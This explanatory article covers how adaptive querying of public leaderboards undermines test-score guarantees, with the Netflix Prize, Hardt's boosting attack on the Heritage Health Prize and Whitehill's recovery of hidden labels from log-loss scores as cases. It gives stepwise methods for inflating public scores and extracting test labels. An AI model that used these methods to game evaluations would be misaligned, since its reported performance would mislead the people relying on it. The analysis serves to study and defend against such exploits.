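# Why machine learning competition leaderboards break the usual statistical guarantees: public scores, private test sets and adaptive querying

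## What a test score guarantees and how competitions use it

In a machine learning competition, teams try to predict answers that the organiser withholds. The organiser publishes one set of examples with answers, for training, and a second set without them. Competitors build models on the first set, submit predictions for the second, and receive a score. A public leaderboard ranks the teams while the contest runs. The most famous early competition was the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009. Kaggle, a company founded in 2010 and owned by Google since 2017, then made such contests routine and has hosted well over a thousand of them.

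A test score matters mainly as a forecast of how the model would do on data that nobody has seen yet. The usual statistical guarantee limits how far off that forecast is likely to be, but only if the model was built without knowledge of the test answers. Every leaderboard score reveals a little about those answers. Competitors use the scores to revise their models and submit again, often for months, and the guarantee then no longer covers what they submit. In real contests, though, the scores have turned out to be far less wrong than is theoretically possible.

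### One model, fixed in advance

The holdout method keeps some labelled data out of training and uses it only to score models. A label is the right answer for one example, such as "spam" for an email, and the data kept back form the holdout set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on how to design a trustworthy leaderboard, defines two quantities. The first is a model's average loss on the n examples in the holdout set, which a leaderboard shows as the public score. Where each prediction is simply right or wrong, this average is the error rate, the number of mistakes divided by n. The second, which nobody can observe directly, is the true score, the loss the model would average on unlimited fresh examples from the same source.

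Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For one model fixed before anyone has looked at the labels,

P(test error and true error differ by more than e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

where P is a probability and e is whatever margin one cares about. To get a margin that holds with 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for e. With n = 4,000 labels the result is 0.0215, or about 2.1 percentage points. So if a model gets 20% of 4,000 test labels wrong, its true error rate lies between roughly 17.9% and 22.1%, and someone who makes statements of this sort will be mistaken at most one time in twenty. The inequality holds for any kind of model and any source of data. The price of that generality is a little slack (for a model near 50% error, the ordinary bell-curve approximation gives a margin of about 1.5 points). Because n sits under a square root, halving the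 margin takes four times as many labels.

Only one step of the proof requires that the model was built without seeing the labels. Each mistake on the holdout set counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0. If the model was fixed before the sample was drawn, these n numbers are independent draws, each equal to 1 with probability exactly equal to the true error rate, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. But someone who has seen the labels could write a "model" that looks up the right answer for each of the 4,000 test examples and flips a coin on everything else. All the numbers would then be 0, although the true error rate is 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model depended on the sample and the numbers were therefore no longer draws with the probability the theorem requires.

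### Many models, and models designed from scores

A competition scores thousands of models on the same labels, so a guarantee for one is not much use. The standard extension is the union bound, the rule that the chance of any of several errors is at most the sum of their separate chances. If k models are all fixed in advance, each has a chance of at most 2 exp(−2ne²) of getting a misleading score, and therefore

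P(any of the k errors is above e) ≤ 2k exp(−2ne²)

At five submissions a day, a team can submit k = 700 models in twenty weeks. With 4,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is then 3.6 percentage points, only about a point and a half wider than for a single model. The margin grows slowly because it depends on k only through its logarithm. Even a million models would widen it only to 4.7 points.

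The union bound also covers scoring all 700 models and then keeping the best. The best score is biased, since the top model got there partly by luck. Suppose all 700 models guess at random, so that each has a true error rate of 50%. On 4,000 labels the typical deviation from that is about 0.8 points, but the luckiest model will show an error rate of around 47.5% and appear 2.5 points better than chance, even though it is no better. For k models and n labels, this bias is of order sqrt(log k / n). The 3.6-point margin already allows for it, because the bound holds for all 700 models at once and so for whichever one somebody picks afterwards. Blum and Hardt prove that any method of computing a leaderboard from n labels has a worst-case error of at least that order, even when every model is fixed ahead of time.

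The bound does not cover a competitor who uses the first score to design the second model. Such a submission is an adaptive query, meaning that its content depends on scores the same holdout set has already returned. Blum and Hardt write each model in this setting as a function of all the earlier models and scores. A different sample of labels would have produced different scores and hence different models, so there is no fixed list of k models to add up over. Listing every model that might have come up would soon make the margin too wide to be useful for a contest of ordinary length. A score on 4,000 labels can take 4,001 values, so the second submission could be any of 4,001 models and the third any of 16 million.

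Both effects come from submitting many models, but they differ in when the models were written. If a competitor writes 700 models in January and submits them over the following months, the union bound fully covers her, even if she picks the one with the highest score. If she submits only two but uses the first score to shape the second, the bound does not strictly apply, though the resulting error must be small because one score gives her little information. With hundreds of submissions, the error can be large. A competitor who combines random guesses that happened to score above chance can push the public score well outside the 3.6-point margin while the true score stays at chance.

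The resulting damage is called adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, defines it as overfitting caused by reuse of the test set, and distinguishes it from other reasons a model may do worse on new data, such as a change in the data. Their survey of 120 Kaggle competitions found little adaptive overfitting, which suggests that the usual case differs from the worst case.

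### How a competition divides its labels

Organisers have known about the problem from the start and designed the competition format around it. On Kaggle, as Roelofs and colleagues describe, the organiser mixes two groups of test examples and releases them all without labels or any sign of which group each example belongs to. Competitors must submit predictions for the whole test set, and the server scores each submission separately on the two groups. The public leaderboard shows the score on the first group. The score on the second stays hidden until the contest closes, when it determines the private leaderboard and the winner.

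In some newer contests, Kaggle withholds the test examples as well as the labels. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, an excerpt from a handbook for competitors, Kaggle publishes a few illustrative examples and swaps in the real test set only when a team submits. This stops competitors from studying the test data, though they still see a public score.

Two further rules restrict what competitors can learn from that score. One is a cap on submissions. Kaggle's documentation, in a copy on Hugging Face, gives the daily limit as five on average, whether a team has one member or five. Some contests also cap the total. *Submission Limits* (jonanakai, 2026), by a competitor in a Zindi contest to find fish ponds in satellite data, reports a limit of five a day and 100 in total, which the organisers had reduced from ten a day and 300 in total. The KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest,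 let teams submit every eight hours in 2011, and one team complained in its report, *A Linear Ensemble of Individual and Blended Models for Music Rating Prediction*, that this made tuning on the leaderboard slow. Caps are meant to slow such tuning by keeping k small, but five submissions a day still add up to 700 in twenty weeks.

The other rule is rounding, which hides nothing if the holdout set is small enough. With 4,000 labels, each correct answer moves the score by 0.00025, so anyone can work out the exact number of correct answers from a score with four decimal places. Rounding to four places conceals this number only when the holdout set is much larger. Organisers also don't always use the rounded score themselves. Kaggle shortens the scores it displays but ranks on full precision. In *Leaderboard score precision*, the competitor binga asked DrivenData for more than four digits, and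 the staff replied that they kept plenty of precision behind the scenes for close calls and advised against caring so much about the public score. Blum and Hardt count both rules among the "poorly understood heuristics" that organisers use for lack of theory.

Before the private scores are released, each Kaggle team chooses which of its submissions will count. A team usually chooses two, according to Packt, and the one that scores better on the private labels determines its final place. If a team chooses none, Kaggle normally enters the submissions with the highest public scores. These are also the submissions most likely to have benefited from luck on the public labels, so a careful team has good reason to make its own choice.

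### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-post rental company, offered a million dollars to whoever could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films, and had to predict 2.8 million more. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and real ratings, so a lower score was better. Its own system, Cinematch, had an RMSE of a little over 0.95.

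The official rules, which Netflix (2006) published at the launch, contain nearly every element of the later Kaggle format. Netflix randomly divided the 2.8 million ratings into a "quiz" subset and a "test" subset, and teams predicted all of them without being told which rating belonged to which subset. The website reported the RMSE on the quiz subset, rounded to the nearest 0.0001, while the RMSE on the test subset stayed secret and decided the prize. Teams had to wait a week between submissions, though Netflix later relaxed the limit to one a day, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. In a tie, the earlier submission won. The quiz score was officially used only for feedback and to set the deadline, which fell thirty days after a team first passed the 10% mark on it.

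*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), a review of the contest for statisticians, reports that the quiz set had 1,408,342 ratings and the test set had 1,408,789. It explains that Netflix separated the two sets to keep contestants from tuning their algorithms on an "answer oracle".

By the last day, 26 July 2009, the race had come down to two alliances of former rivals. According to Netflix's account when it awarded the prize, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its final entry 24 minutes before the close. Twenty minutes later, a team called The Ensemble submitted an entry that appeared slightly better on the public leaderboard. KDnuggets (2009), a data-mining newsletter, reported improvements of 10.10% for The Ensemble and 10.09% for its rival, and added that nobody yet knew who had won. The scores were as follows:

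| Entry | Quiz RMSE (public) | Test RMSE (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematch, 2006 | 0.9514 | 0.9525 | 0.0011 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, 2009 | 0.8554 | 0.8567 | 0.0013 |
| The Ensemble, 2009 | 0.8553 | 0.8567 | 0.0014 |

In the Netflix Prize, The Ensemble led on the public labels and tied with BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the private ones. Feuerverger and colleagues report test scores of 0.856704 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and 0.856714 for The Ensemble, but the rules used only four decimal places. The million dollars went to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because it had submitted twenty minutes earlier.

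Both finalists did worse on the test set than on the quiz set. Most of this gap seems to come from the test set being slightly harder to predict, rather than from three years of tuning. Cinematch, which nobody had tuned on the quiz scores, also did worse on the test set, by 0.0011. If the extra difficulty scales with a model's error, it accounts for about 0.0010 of the finalists' gap, leaving 0.0003 or 0.0004 for everything else, including adaptive overfitting. This estimate is rough because the test set may not have been harder for every model to the same degree.

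The winners had made their own estimate before they knew the result, and they had reason to, because they were using the leaderboard in an unusually direct way. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain the method. The team had some 800 different sets of predictions and wanted the weighted combination that best fitted the quiz ratings. Ordinary regression finds the weights, but it requires, for each set of predictions x, the sum of the products of x with the true ratings y, and the true ratings were hidden. A line of school algebra gets round this:

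sum of xy = ½ (sum of y² + sum of x² − sum of (y − x)²)

The first term on the right depends only on the variance of the quiz ratings, which the contestants knew. They could compute the second from their own predictions. The third is the number of ratings times the squared RMSE, which the leaderboard had reported. Each returned score thus supplied one of the missing sums, and the team could run a regression on 1.4 million ratings that it had never seen. The final model depended on earlier public scores, so the union bound does not cover it.

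For a regression with a fixed set of p predictors on N ratings, the expected gap between quiz and test is 2p/N in squared error, by a textbook formula. With 800 predictors, that is about 0.0007 in RMSE. The team reduced it with ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero. This lowered the effective number of predictors from 820 to about 521 and the expected gap to a little over 0.0004. The observed gap, after the Cinematch correction, was 0.0003. The agreement is partly luck, because the team estimated the random variation between quiz and test scores at about 0.0007, but it suggests that the overfitting was real and very small.

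Töscher and colleagues also considered keeping only the best 200 of the 800 predictors, but warned that this would not cut the overfitting by three quarters. The formula assumes a fixed set of predictors, and some of the 200 would have been selected because they matched the quiz ratings by chance. They found no good way to estimate the resulting gap between quiz and test scores. Even with a public improvement of 10.09%, they wrote, they had no guarantee that they had passed 10% on the private test set.

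The large size of the quiz set explains much of this good outcome. With 4,000 ratings instead of 1.4 million, and the same 800 predictors, the formula gives an expected gap of 0.4 in squared error, more than half of the winners' entire error. Rounding also helped Netflix. With 1.4 million ratings, a step of 0.0001 in the score corresponds to about 240 units of total squared error, while changing a single prediction on the one-to-five-star scale can change the total by at most 16.

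### The luck of the winner

A private score restores the guarantee because competitors choose their final models without feedback from the private labels. Those models depend on the public labels in many ways, but if the split was random, the public scores carry no information about the private labels. Each final entry can therefore be treated as a model fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each entry, and the union bound extends it to all of them together. With 1,000 teams, two entries each and 4,000 private labels, all private scores are within 3.8 points of their true scores with 95% confidence, however much the teams tuned on the public leaderboard.

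The bias from picking the best score remains even when each score is used only once. Suppose 1,000 teams enter models that all have a true error rate of 20% and make their mistakes independently. The winner will then show an error rate of about 18%. The bias is usually smaller in practice because real entries resemble one another and tend to fail on the same examples. But it always favors the winner, so the top score on a private leaderboard slightly overstates how well the problem has been solved.

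Some contests' rules on final entries inflate the winning score further. DrivenData automatically counts the submission with the best private score, as its staff told a competitor in IgChar, in *Can participants select which submissions will be considered at the end*. One competitor pointed out in the forum thread *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score* that a team could submit the same model with its decision threshold at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and the private labels would then determine which threshold counted. Teams get no feedback from the private labels, so this is selection among fixed models and the union bound covers it. But k is now the number of all submissions in the contest instead of two per team, and submitting more improves a team's chances.

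The guarantee also covers only fresh data from the same source, but organisers sometimes want to know how models will perform on data from a different source, such as a later period. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a history of the platform drawn from its own records, describes a contest to forecast the daily sales of items at Walmart, in which the public scores came from one period and the private scores from a later one. Many of the leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05, because sales had been rising in the public period and had risen in June in earlier years. Sales did not rise in June 2016, so these teams' forecasts were too high and they fell in the private ranking. The teams had tuned to the public score and the market had also changed, but the two scores alone do not show how much each contributed to the fall.

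## The Heritage Health Prize: climbing a public leaderboard with random guesses

In 2015 Moritz Hardt, co-author of *The Ladder*, showed how to climb a public leaderboard without looking at the data or training a model, using only several hundred submissions and their scores. He simulated the method on the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest offering three million dollars, and estimated that it might have lifted a competitor from 146th place to sixth with no progress on the actual problem.

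### Guess, select and vote

Take a contest that asks for a yes or a no on each of 12,000 examples. The organiser computes the public score on 4,000 of the labels and keeps the other 8,000 for the private score, the same sizes that Blum and Hardt used in their experiment. The competitor proceeds as follows:

1. Write 700 lists of 12,000 random answers, tossing a coin for each answer.
2. Submit all the lists and note their public error rates.
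3. Discard every list with an error rate of one half or more.
4. For each example, take the majority answer among the lists that remain, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt call this the boosting attack, after a standard technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. In ordinary boosting, each weak predictor has some connection with the answers, whereas here the lists are random. The final submission still gets about 59% of the public labels right, but only about 50% of the private ones. The competitor doesn't need to know which examples are public.

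The 59% comes from a short calculation. On n labels, the error rate of a random list varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2 sqrt(n)), which is 0.79 percentage points for n = 4,000. About half the lists, or 350, land on the good side. Their average distance from one half is 0.8 standard deviations (the mean of one side of a bell curve), so that

accuracy of a kept list on the public labels ≈ 1/2 + 0.4/sqrt(n)

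For 4,000 labels this is 50.63%. A single list is therefore almost worthless, even on the public labels.

The vote relies on a slightly stronger fact, that a kept list has this same small advantage on every public label. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove this in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. All possible lists were equally likely before submission, so among lists with the same score, every possible set of correct labels is equally likely. A list that scores 50.63% is therefore right on any particular public label with probability 0.5063. They also show that, once the scores are known, whether one list is right on that label is independent of whether the others are.

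For one public label, then, there are 350 independent votes. On average 177.2 of them are correct, which is 2.2 more than half. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of 9.4, so the expected surplus is 0.236 standard deviations, and the bell curve gives the majority a 59.3% chance of being right. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of votes and the noise only as its square root, which is why many tiny advantages add up. As long as k is well below n, the general result is

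public accuracy of the vote ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 sqrt(k/n)

Selecting lists this way does not improve the expected score on the private labels. The competitor selected lists by their public scores, which do not depend on the private labels, so each kept list's answers to the private examples are still random 50/50 guesses. A majority vote of these guesses is also a 50/50 guess. With 8,000 private labels, the final score will usually be within about one percentage point of 50%.

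An experiment by Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, supports the calculation. Zheng used a version of the attack that reverses every answer in a below-chance list instead of discarding the list. A list that is wrong 51% of the time becomes right 51% of the time, so the vote can include all k lists. On a leaderboard with 1,000 labels, Zheng's public accuracy rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% the calculation predicts. With 4,000 labels and 700 submissions, this version would reach 63%. For the original version, Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives somewhat lower figures than the calculation: 55% rather than 57% when k is a tenth of n, and 67% rather than 71% when k equals n.

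A competitor can do better by giving more weight to lists that scored further from one half. Smith and Ullman (2025) teach this version of the attack in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, and its calculated score is about 66% with 4,000 labels and 700 submissions. That is close to the limit for this kind of attack, because Feldman and colleagues prove that when the submissions are random and the competitor decides each label separately, the best rule for combining them is nearly identical to this weighted vote for yes-or-no labels.

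### One adaptive submission is enough

Only the last of the 701 submissions, the vote, is an adaptive query. The competitor could write all 700 random lists before the contest opens, so the union bound would cover them, and with 95% confidence all their public scores are within 3.6 points of the true 50%. The vote's public score is 9.3 points off. One revision is enough to produce this error because it draws on all 700 earlier scores at once.

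The same thing can happen to someone who isn't trying to cheat. Smith describes an analyst who has a table of yes-or-no features and wants to predict an outcome. She checks how well each feature predicts it, keeps those that do better than chance, and combines them by vote. If none of the features is related to the outcome, this seemingly sensible analysis is the boosting attack run on her own data. The winners of the Netflix Prize did something similar with about 800 submissions, but against 1.4 million ratings, so k/n was only about 0.0006, some 300 times smaller than the 0.175 in the example above.

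There is a general reason why the error can grow like sqrt(k/n), and it comes from counting transcripts. A transcript is the full sequence of answers that a leaderboard has given to a competitor. The original attack uses only one fact about each score, whether it was below one half. Once the 700 lists exist, the final submission depends only on 700 yes-or-no answers, so there are at most 2^700 final submissions that the competitor could ever make. In principle she could write them all down before the organiser draws a single label. Each would then be a model fixed in advance, and the union bound would apply to the whole collection:

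P(the final score is off by more than e) ≤ 2 × 2^k × exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

e = sqrt((k ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n))

With n = 4,000 labels and k = 700 submissions, the margin is 24.7 points. The bound now contains the logarithm of 2^k, which is k times a constant, instead of the logarithm of k, as it did for models fixed in advance. The margin therefore grows like sqrt(k/n) rather than sqrt(log k / n).

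Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state the principle more broadly in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If k bits can record everything an analyst has learned from a data set, there are at most 2^k analyses she could run next, and a union bound over them is valid however she chooses among them. The bound therefore also holds for a competitor who redesigns her model after every answer. Her possible submissions then form a tree that branches in two at each step, and counting every branch at every level only about doubles the total, which hardly changes the margin.

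The table compares the two margins with what the original attack achieves on 4,000 labels. All values are calculated, and the true accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Random submissions | Public accuracy of the vote | Margin if all models are fixed in advance | Margin from counting yes-or-no transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 3.2 points | 9.6 points |
| 700 | 59.3% | 3.6 points | 24.7 points |
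| 2,000 | 65.5% | 3.8 points | 41.7 points |

The vote's gain exceeds the margin for fixed models after about 80 submissions, or sixteen days at five a day. It stays well inside the transcript margin, as it must, but the two grow at the same rate. Nobody can therefore prove a margin for ordinary leaderboards that grows more slowly than sqrt(k/n), because the attack would violate it, and only the constant can be improved. Zheng's version gains 13 points from one yes-or-no answer per submission, so the worst case for such answers is between 13 and 25 points at these sizes.

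Real leaderboards return more than a yes or no. For exact scores, Feldman and colleagues count (n+1)^k possible transcripts. The same formula then gives a margin of 85 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee. Exact scores can also reveal individual labels, a weakness that the boosting attack doesn't exploit.

An organiser could avoid reusing labels by scoring each submission on its own share of them. But dividing 4,000 labels among 700 submissions leaves fewer than six for each. Smith shows that the error of this scheme also grows roughly like sqrt(k/n), with an extra logarithmic factor. Against a determined attacker, scoring every submission on all 4,000 labels is therefore hardly better than scoring each on about six separate labels.

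Contests with more than two classes are harder to attack this way. A random guess among ten classes is right only a tenth of the time, and a wrong guess leaves nine other possibilities. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of submissions needed for a given gap grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels. In practice, a competitor usually has a model that narrows each example down to two or three plausible classes, which removes much of the protection.

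### Why rounding does not help

When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is enough to show the exact score on a holdout set of 4,000 labels. The attack would also work with this rounding on a much larger set, because the competitor only needs to know whether a score is above or below one half. The scores of random lists vary by an amount on the order of 1/sqrt(n), where n is the number of labels, and Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/sqrt(n). This is 0.0158 for 4,000 labels, and five decimal places are accurate enough for up to ten billion labels.

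Suppose the organiser rounded scores to two decimals instead, so that most random lists showed an error rate of 0.49, 0.50 or 0.51. The competitor would keep only the lists showing 0.49 or less. There would be about 185 of these instead of 350, but they would have a larger advantage, because the rounding would have removed the lists closest to one half. By the same calculation as before, the vote would reach 60.5%, slightly more than with the selection by exact scores in step 3.

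Much coarser rounding defeats the simple form of the attack. If the leaderboard moved in steps of 0.1, practically every random list would show 0.5, and the attacker couldn't tell which lists were better. But the leaderboard would also be useless for ranking, since dozens of good teams would share one score. A competitor could also look for a submission near the boundary between two displayed values, where a small change in accuracy would again change the score shown.

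*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of rounding could solve the problem in principle. The result covers every deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same question about the same data. An attacker with unlimited computing power can force any such rule into an error of more than ten points with on the order of n log n questions. If the rule depends only on how a submission does on the hidden examples, as a rounded score does, the attacker works out what the rule would answer for every data set the organiser might hold. She then picks a question for which any acceptable answer rules out a fixed share of the remaining data sets, and repeats this until only the real one is left. Rules that add random noise can answer about n² questions.

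This theorem matters less in an actual contest than it might seem, because with 4,000 labels n log n is already over 30,000, and no competitor can simulate every possible data set. Cohen and colleagues also show that, against attackers with realistic computing power, a deterministic rule can do as well as a random one if it generates noise-like numbers from the data itself (assuming that secure generators of such numbers exist). To make adaptive queries less effective, an organiser therefore has to disturb the answers unpredictably or, as the Ladder does, withhold most of them, and rounding does neither.

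### From coin tosses to a real contest

An accuracy of 59% would not put a competitor near the top of most real contests, but she can start from a good model and use the attack only where that model is unsure. Suppose the model is certain, and right, about 3,200 of the 4,000 public labels and guesses the other 800 at random. Its true accuracy is 90%. If she randomises only the uncertain answers in 700 submissions and takes the vote, she gets about 70% of the 800 right instead of 50%. Her public accuracy rises to 94%, while her private accuracy stays at 90%. The gain is smaller than the nine points available from pure guessing, but four points near the top of a leaderboard can move her up many places.

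Hardt used a version of this idea for the Heritage Health Prize. Heritage Provider Network, a Californian health-care company, sponsored the contest, which ran on Kaggle from April 2011 to April 2013. Competitors received anonymised medical records and had to predict how many days each patient would spend in hospital. They sent in more than 39,000 entries (Heritage Provider Network, 2013). The $3 million prize required a set level of accuracy, which nobody had reached by June 2013. *$3million Heritage Health Prize Challenge Continues* (Heritage Provider Network, 2013) reports that the company then gave $500,000 to the leading team, POWERDOT.

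The original attack needs yes-or-no labels, but here the labels were numbers. Hardt adapted it by starting from two solutions, each with a prediction for every patient. For each patient, a coin toss decides which of the two predictions to use. The competitor submits several hundred of these mixtures and keeps those that score better than the average of the two originals. The final solution uses, for each patient, the original prediction that appears in most of the mixtures kept. The original attack is a special case in which one solution is yes for every label and the other is no.

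Hardt did not have the true labels, so he invented plausible ones, as described in his notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*. The test set had 70,943 patients, and the public score used 30% of them, or about 21,300. The score was a root mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so lower was better and an error of one day counted for more on a short stay than on a long one. Kaggle had disclosed the scores of two trivial entries: 0.522226 for predicting zero days for everyone, and 0.486459 for the best constant prediction, about 0.21 days. Hardt used these scores to infer the average and spread of the labels on the log scale. He then drew random labels to match, assuming that most patients spent no time in hospital and that the stays of the rest were spread evenly on that scale.

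He made the two starting solutions by adding independent random noise to two copies of the invented labels, enough to give them scores of about 0.46. The attack improved the public score from 0.462311, which would have ranked 146th, to 0.451868, which would have ranked sixth. It took about 700 submissions, roughly one a day for two years, which is realistic given that one real team made 671.

A 2.3% gain in the score was worth 140 places because the field was so crowded. KDnuggets' *Heritage Health Prize final data* (2011) reported in the contest's first summer that the hundredth entry was only 4% behind the leader. First place was harder to reach because there was a clear gap at the top. To reach it, the notebook runs the attack five times, with 500 submissions per run, and feeds the results of earlier runs into later ones.

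Hardt warned against treating the numbers as definitive, because they all depend on his modelling assumptions. One of these is wrong. The notebook uses 0.522226 as the average of the squared logarithmic labels, but the published score is the square root of that average, so the correct value is about 0.273. The error means that about 9% of the simulated patients go to hospital instead of 18%, and their stays are far too long. It has little effect on the improvement, which is about 0.01 with either value according to the formula for the vote, which also applies to numerical predictions. For the notebook's own settings, the formula predicts a final score of about 0.451, very close to what Hardt found.

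The choice of starting solutions matters much more. For each patient, the attack picks whichever prediction is closer to the truth, so its gain depends on how much the two solutions' errors differ. Hardt's solutions had independent errors, which favors the attack. Two real models trained on the same records would tend to fail on the same patients. If their squared errors differed only a fifth as much from patient to patient, the score would improve by about 0.002 instead of 0.010. According to the notebook, similar solutions give small improvements. A competitor could add noise to her second solution to make it more different, but the attack would then start from a worse average score. Sixth place is therefore probably too optimistic for a competitor with two ordinary models and 700 submissions, although Hardt did not try to tune the attack to this contest and never used the patients' records.

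The simulation covers only the public labels, so it has no private score, but the expected one is easy to work out. For patients outside the public set, the vote picks between the two original predictions at random, so the expected mean squared error is the average of theirs. The competitor would have stayed at about 0.462 on the private leaderboard, and since only private scores counted towards the prize money, the climb would have earned her nothing. Still, Zheng points out that inflated scores push honest teams down the public ranking and tempt inexperienced ones to overfit too. An attacker who trusted the public score would also have chosen the boosted submission as a final entry over a better model.

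## A cancer-screening contest: reading hidden labels from the reported score

The boosting attack learns one yes-or-no fact from each score and uses it to guess every public label slightly more accurately. When a contest scores probabilities instead of plain answers, a competitor can work out the exact labels, a few per submission. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Jacob Whitehill (2018) describes doing this in a 2017 contest on cervical cancer screening. He made fewer than a hundred submissions, trained no classifier and never downloaded the training set, yet he finished the first stage with a perfect score, in fourth place out of 848.

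Intel and MobileODT, which makes portable devices for cervical examinations, sponsored the contest on Kaggle. Competitors had to identify which of three cervix types each image showed. According to Intel's announcement, which NikKTech reprinted, knowing the type helps doctors avoid ineffective treatments and refer patients who need more advanced care. There were 1,821 labelled training images and 512 test images. In the first stage, Kaggle accepted five submissions a day and scored each on all 512 test labels.

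### What one score reveals

The contest used log-loss. For every example, a competitor states a probability for each class, and the score depends on the probability she gave to the correct one:

log-loss = −(1/n) × sum of ln(probability given to the correct class)

A probability of 0.9 for the correct class adds 0.105 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes greatly worsen the score. A perfect score is 0. Someone who gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3 scores ln 3, or 1.0986, whatever the labels are.

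Since the competitor picks the probabilities, she can pick them so that every possible set of labels produces a different score. Take three examples with yes-or-no labels, and submit probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17 for "yes". The odds are then 2, 4 and 16 to one. If the first label is yes rather than no, the total loss falls by ln 2. For the second label it falls by twice that amount, and for the third by four times. The eight possible scores are:

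| First label | Second label | Third label | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1.847 |
| yes | no | no | 1.616 |
| no | yes | no | 1.385 |
| yes | yes | no | 1.154 |
| no | no | yes | 0.923 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.692 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.461 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.230 |

The labels work like the digits of a binary number, and each row's score is 0.231 lower than the one before, so even a score rounded to one decimal place would distinguish all eight rows.

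*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a competitor can work out every label in a test set of any size from one score, if the arithmetic has unlimited precision. The competitor uses prime numbers as the odds. With odds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the competitor can convert the score into the product of the primes whose labels are yes. A product of 165 can only be 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth labels are yes. On an ordinary computer, this method recovered up to ten labels from one score without error.

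Other scoring rules leak labels in the same way. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the powers-of-two construction to a broad family of rules, including squared error.

### Six labels at a time

Whitehill worked through the test set in small batches. In each submission, he gave the labels he already knew a probability close to 1, so they added almost nothing to the loss. He gave images left for later batches a probability of 1/3 for each class, so each added exactly ln 3. Subtracting these known amounts left the loss from the current batch. He then tried every possible labelling of that batch, only 729 for six images with three classes, to find the one that matched.

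The number of labels per submission is limited because the possible losses crowd together. Organisers often replace any probability below some minimum g, such as 10^−15, with g itself. At that setting a single label can add at most 34.5 to the total loss. With c classes and m probed labels there are c^m labellings to fit into this range, and Whitehill proves that the smallest gap between their average losses satisfies

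gap ≤ [ln(1 − (c − 1)g) − ln g] / (c^m − 1)

For three classes, the largest possible gap is 0.047 with six labels and about 0.0006 with ten. The gap the attacker needs depends on how the score is rounded. The leaderboard showed an average over 512 images to five decimal places, so one step in the last place corresponded to 0.00512 in total loss. Divided among the probed labels, that is 0.00085 each for six labels and 0.0005 each for ten. With eleven labels, the largest possible gap falls to 0.0002, which is too small, so no choice of probabilities could reveal eleven at a time. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not show that ten would work.

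In practice, Whitehill read six labels at a time. He drew about 10,000 random sets of probabilities and kept the one with the largest gap, which was 0.0015 for six labels. For seven, he never found a gap above 0.0001. Random probabilities space the losses unevenly. If he had spaced them evenly, as in the three-label example, he could have read eight labels at a time.

Whitehill began with two submissions that probed one label each, to test his code. He then probed four labels in each of the next thirty and six in each of the rest. After 98 rounds, about twenty days' worth of submissions, he had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000. He came fourth because others had reached the same score before him. He leaves open whether they had cheated, but a loss that rounds to 0.00000 requires an average confidence above 99.999% in the right answer, which is hard to believe of a classifier trained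 on 1,821 images.

His final submission was in effect the lookup table to which Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, since it matched every test label but could not predict anything else. With 98 submissions and 512 yes-or-no labels, the boosting attack would have reached a public accuracy of only about 60%. It uses one bit of information from each score, whereas distinguishing 729 labellings requires 9.5 bits. However, the boosting attack is harder to block because it still works when scores contain small errors, while exact recovery depends on telling neighbouring scores apart.

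Competitors use such methods too. In Towards Data Science's *How to LB probe on Kaggle*, a team explains how it took first place on the public leaderboard of an earthquake-prediction contest with 4,500 teams. It used mixed integer programming, an optimisation method, to narrow down the feasible solutions based on the returned scores.

### AUC gives away less

Log-loss is easy to exploit because it adds up a separate term for each example. Many contests with yes-or-no labels instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example received the higher value. Random guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

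An AUC can still identify labels exactly in a small enough test set. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four test cases and submitted values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the reported AUC is 0.75, the first and third cases must be positive and the other two negative, because no other labelling gives that score. A perfect AUC of 1 would narrow the labels down less, since three different labellings produce it.

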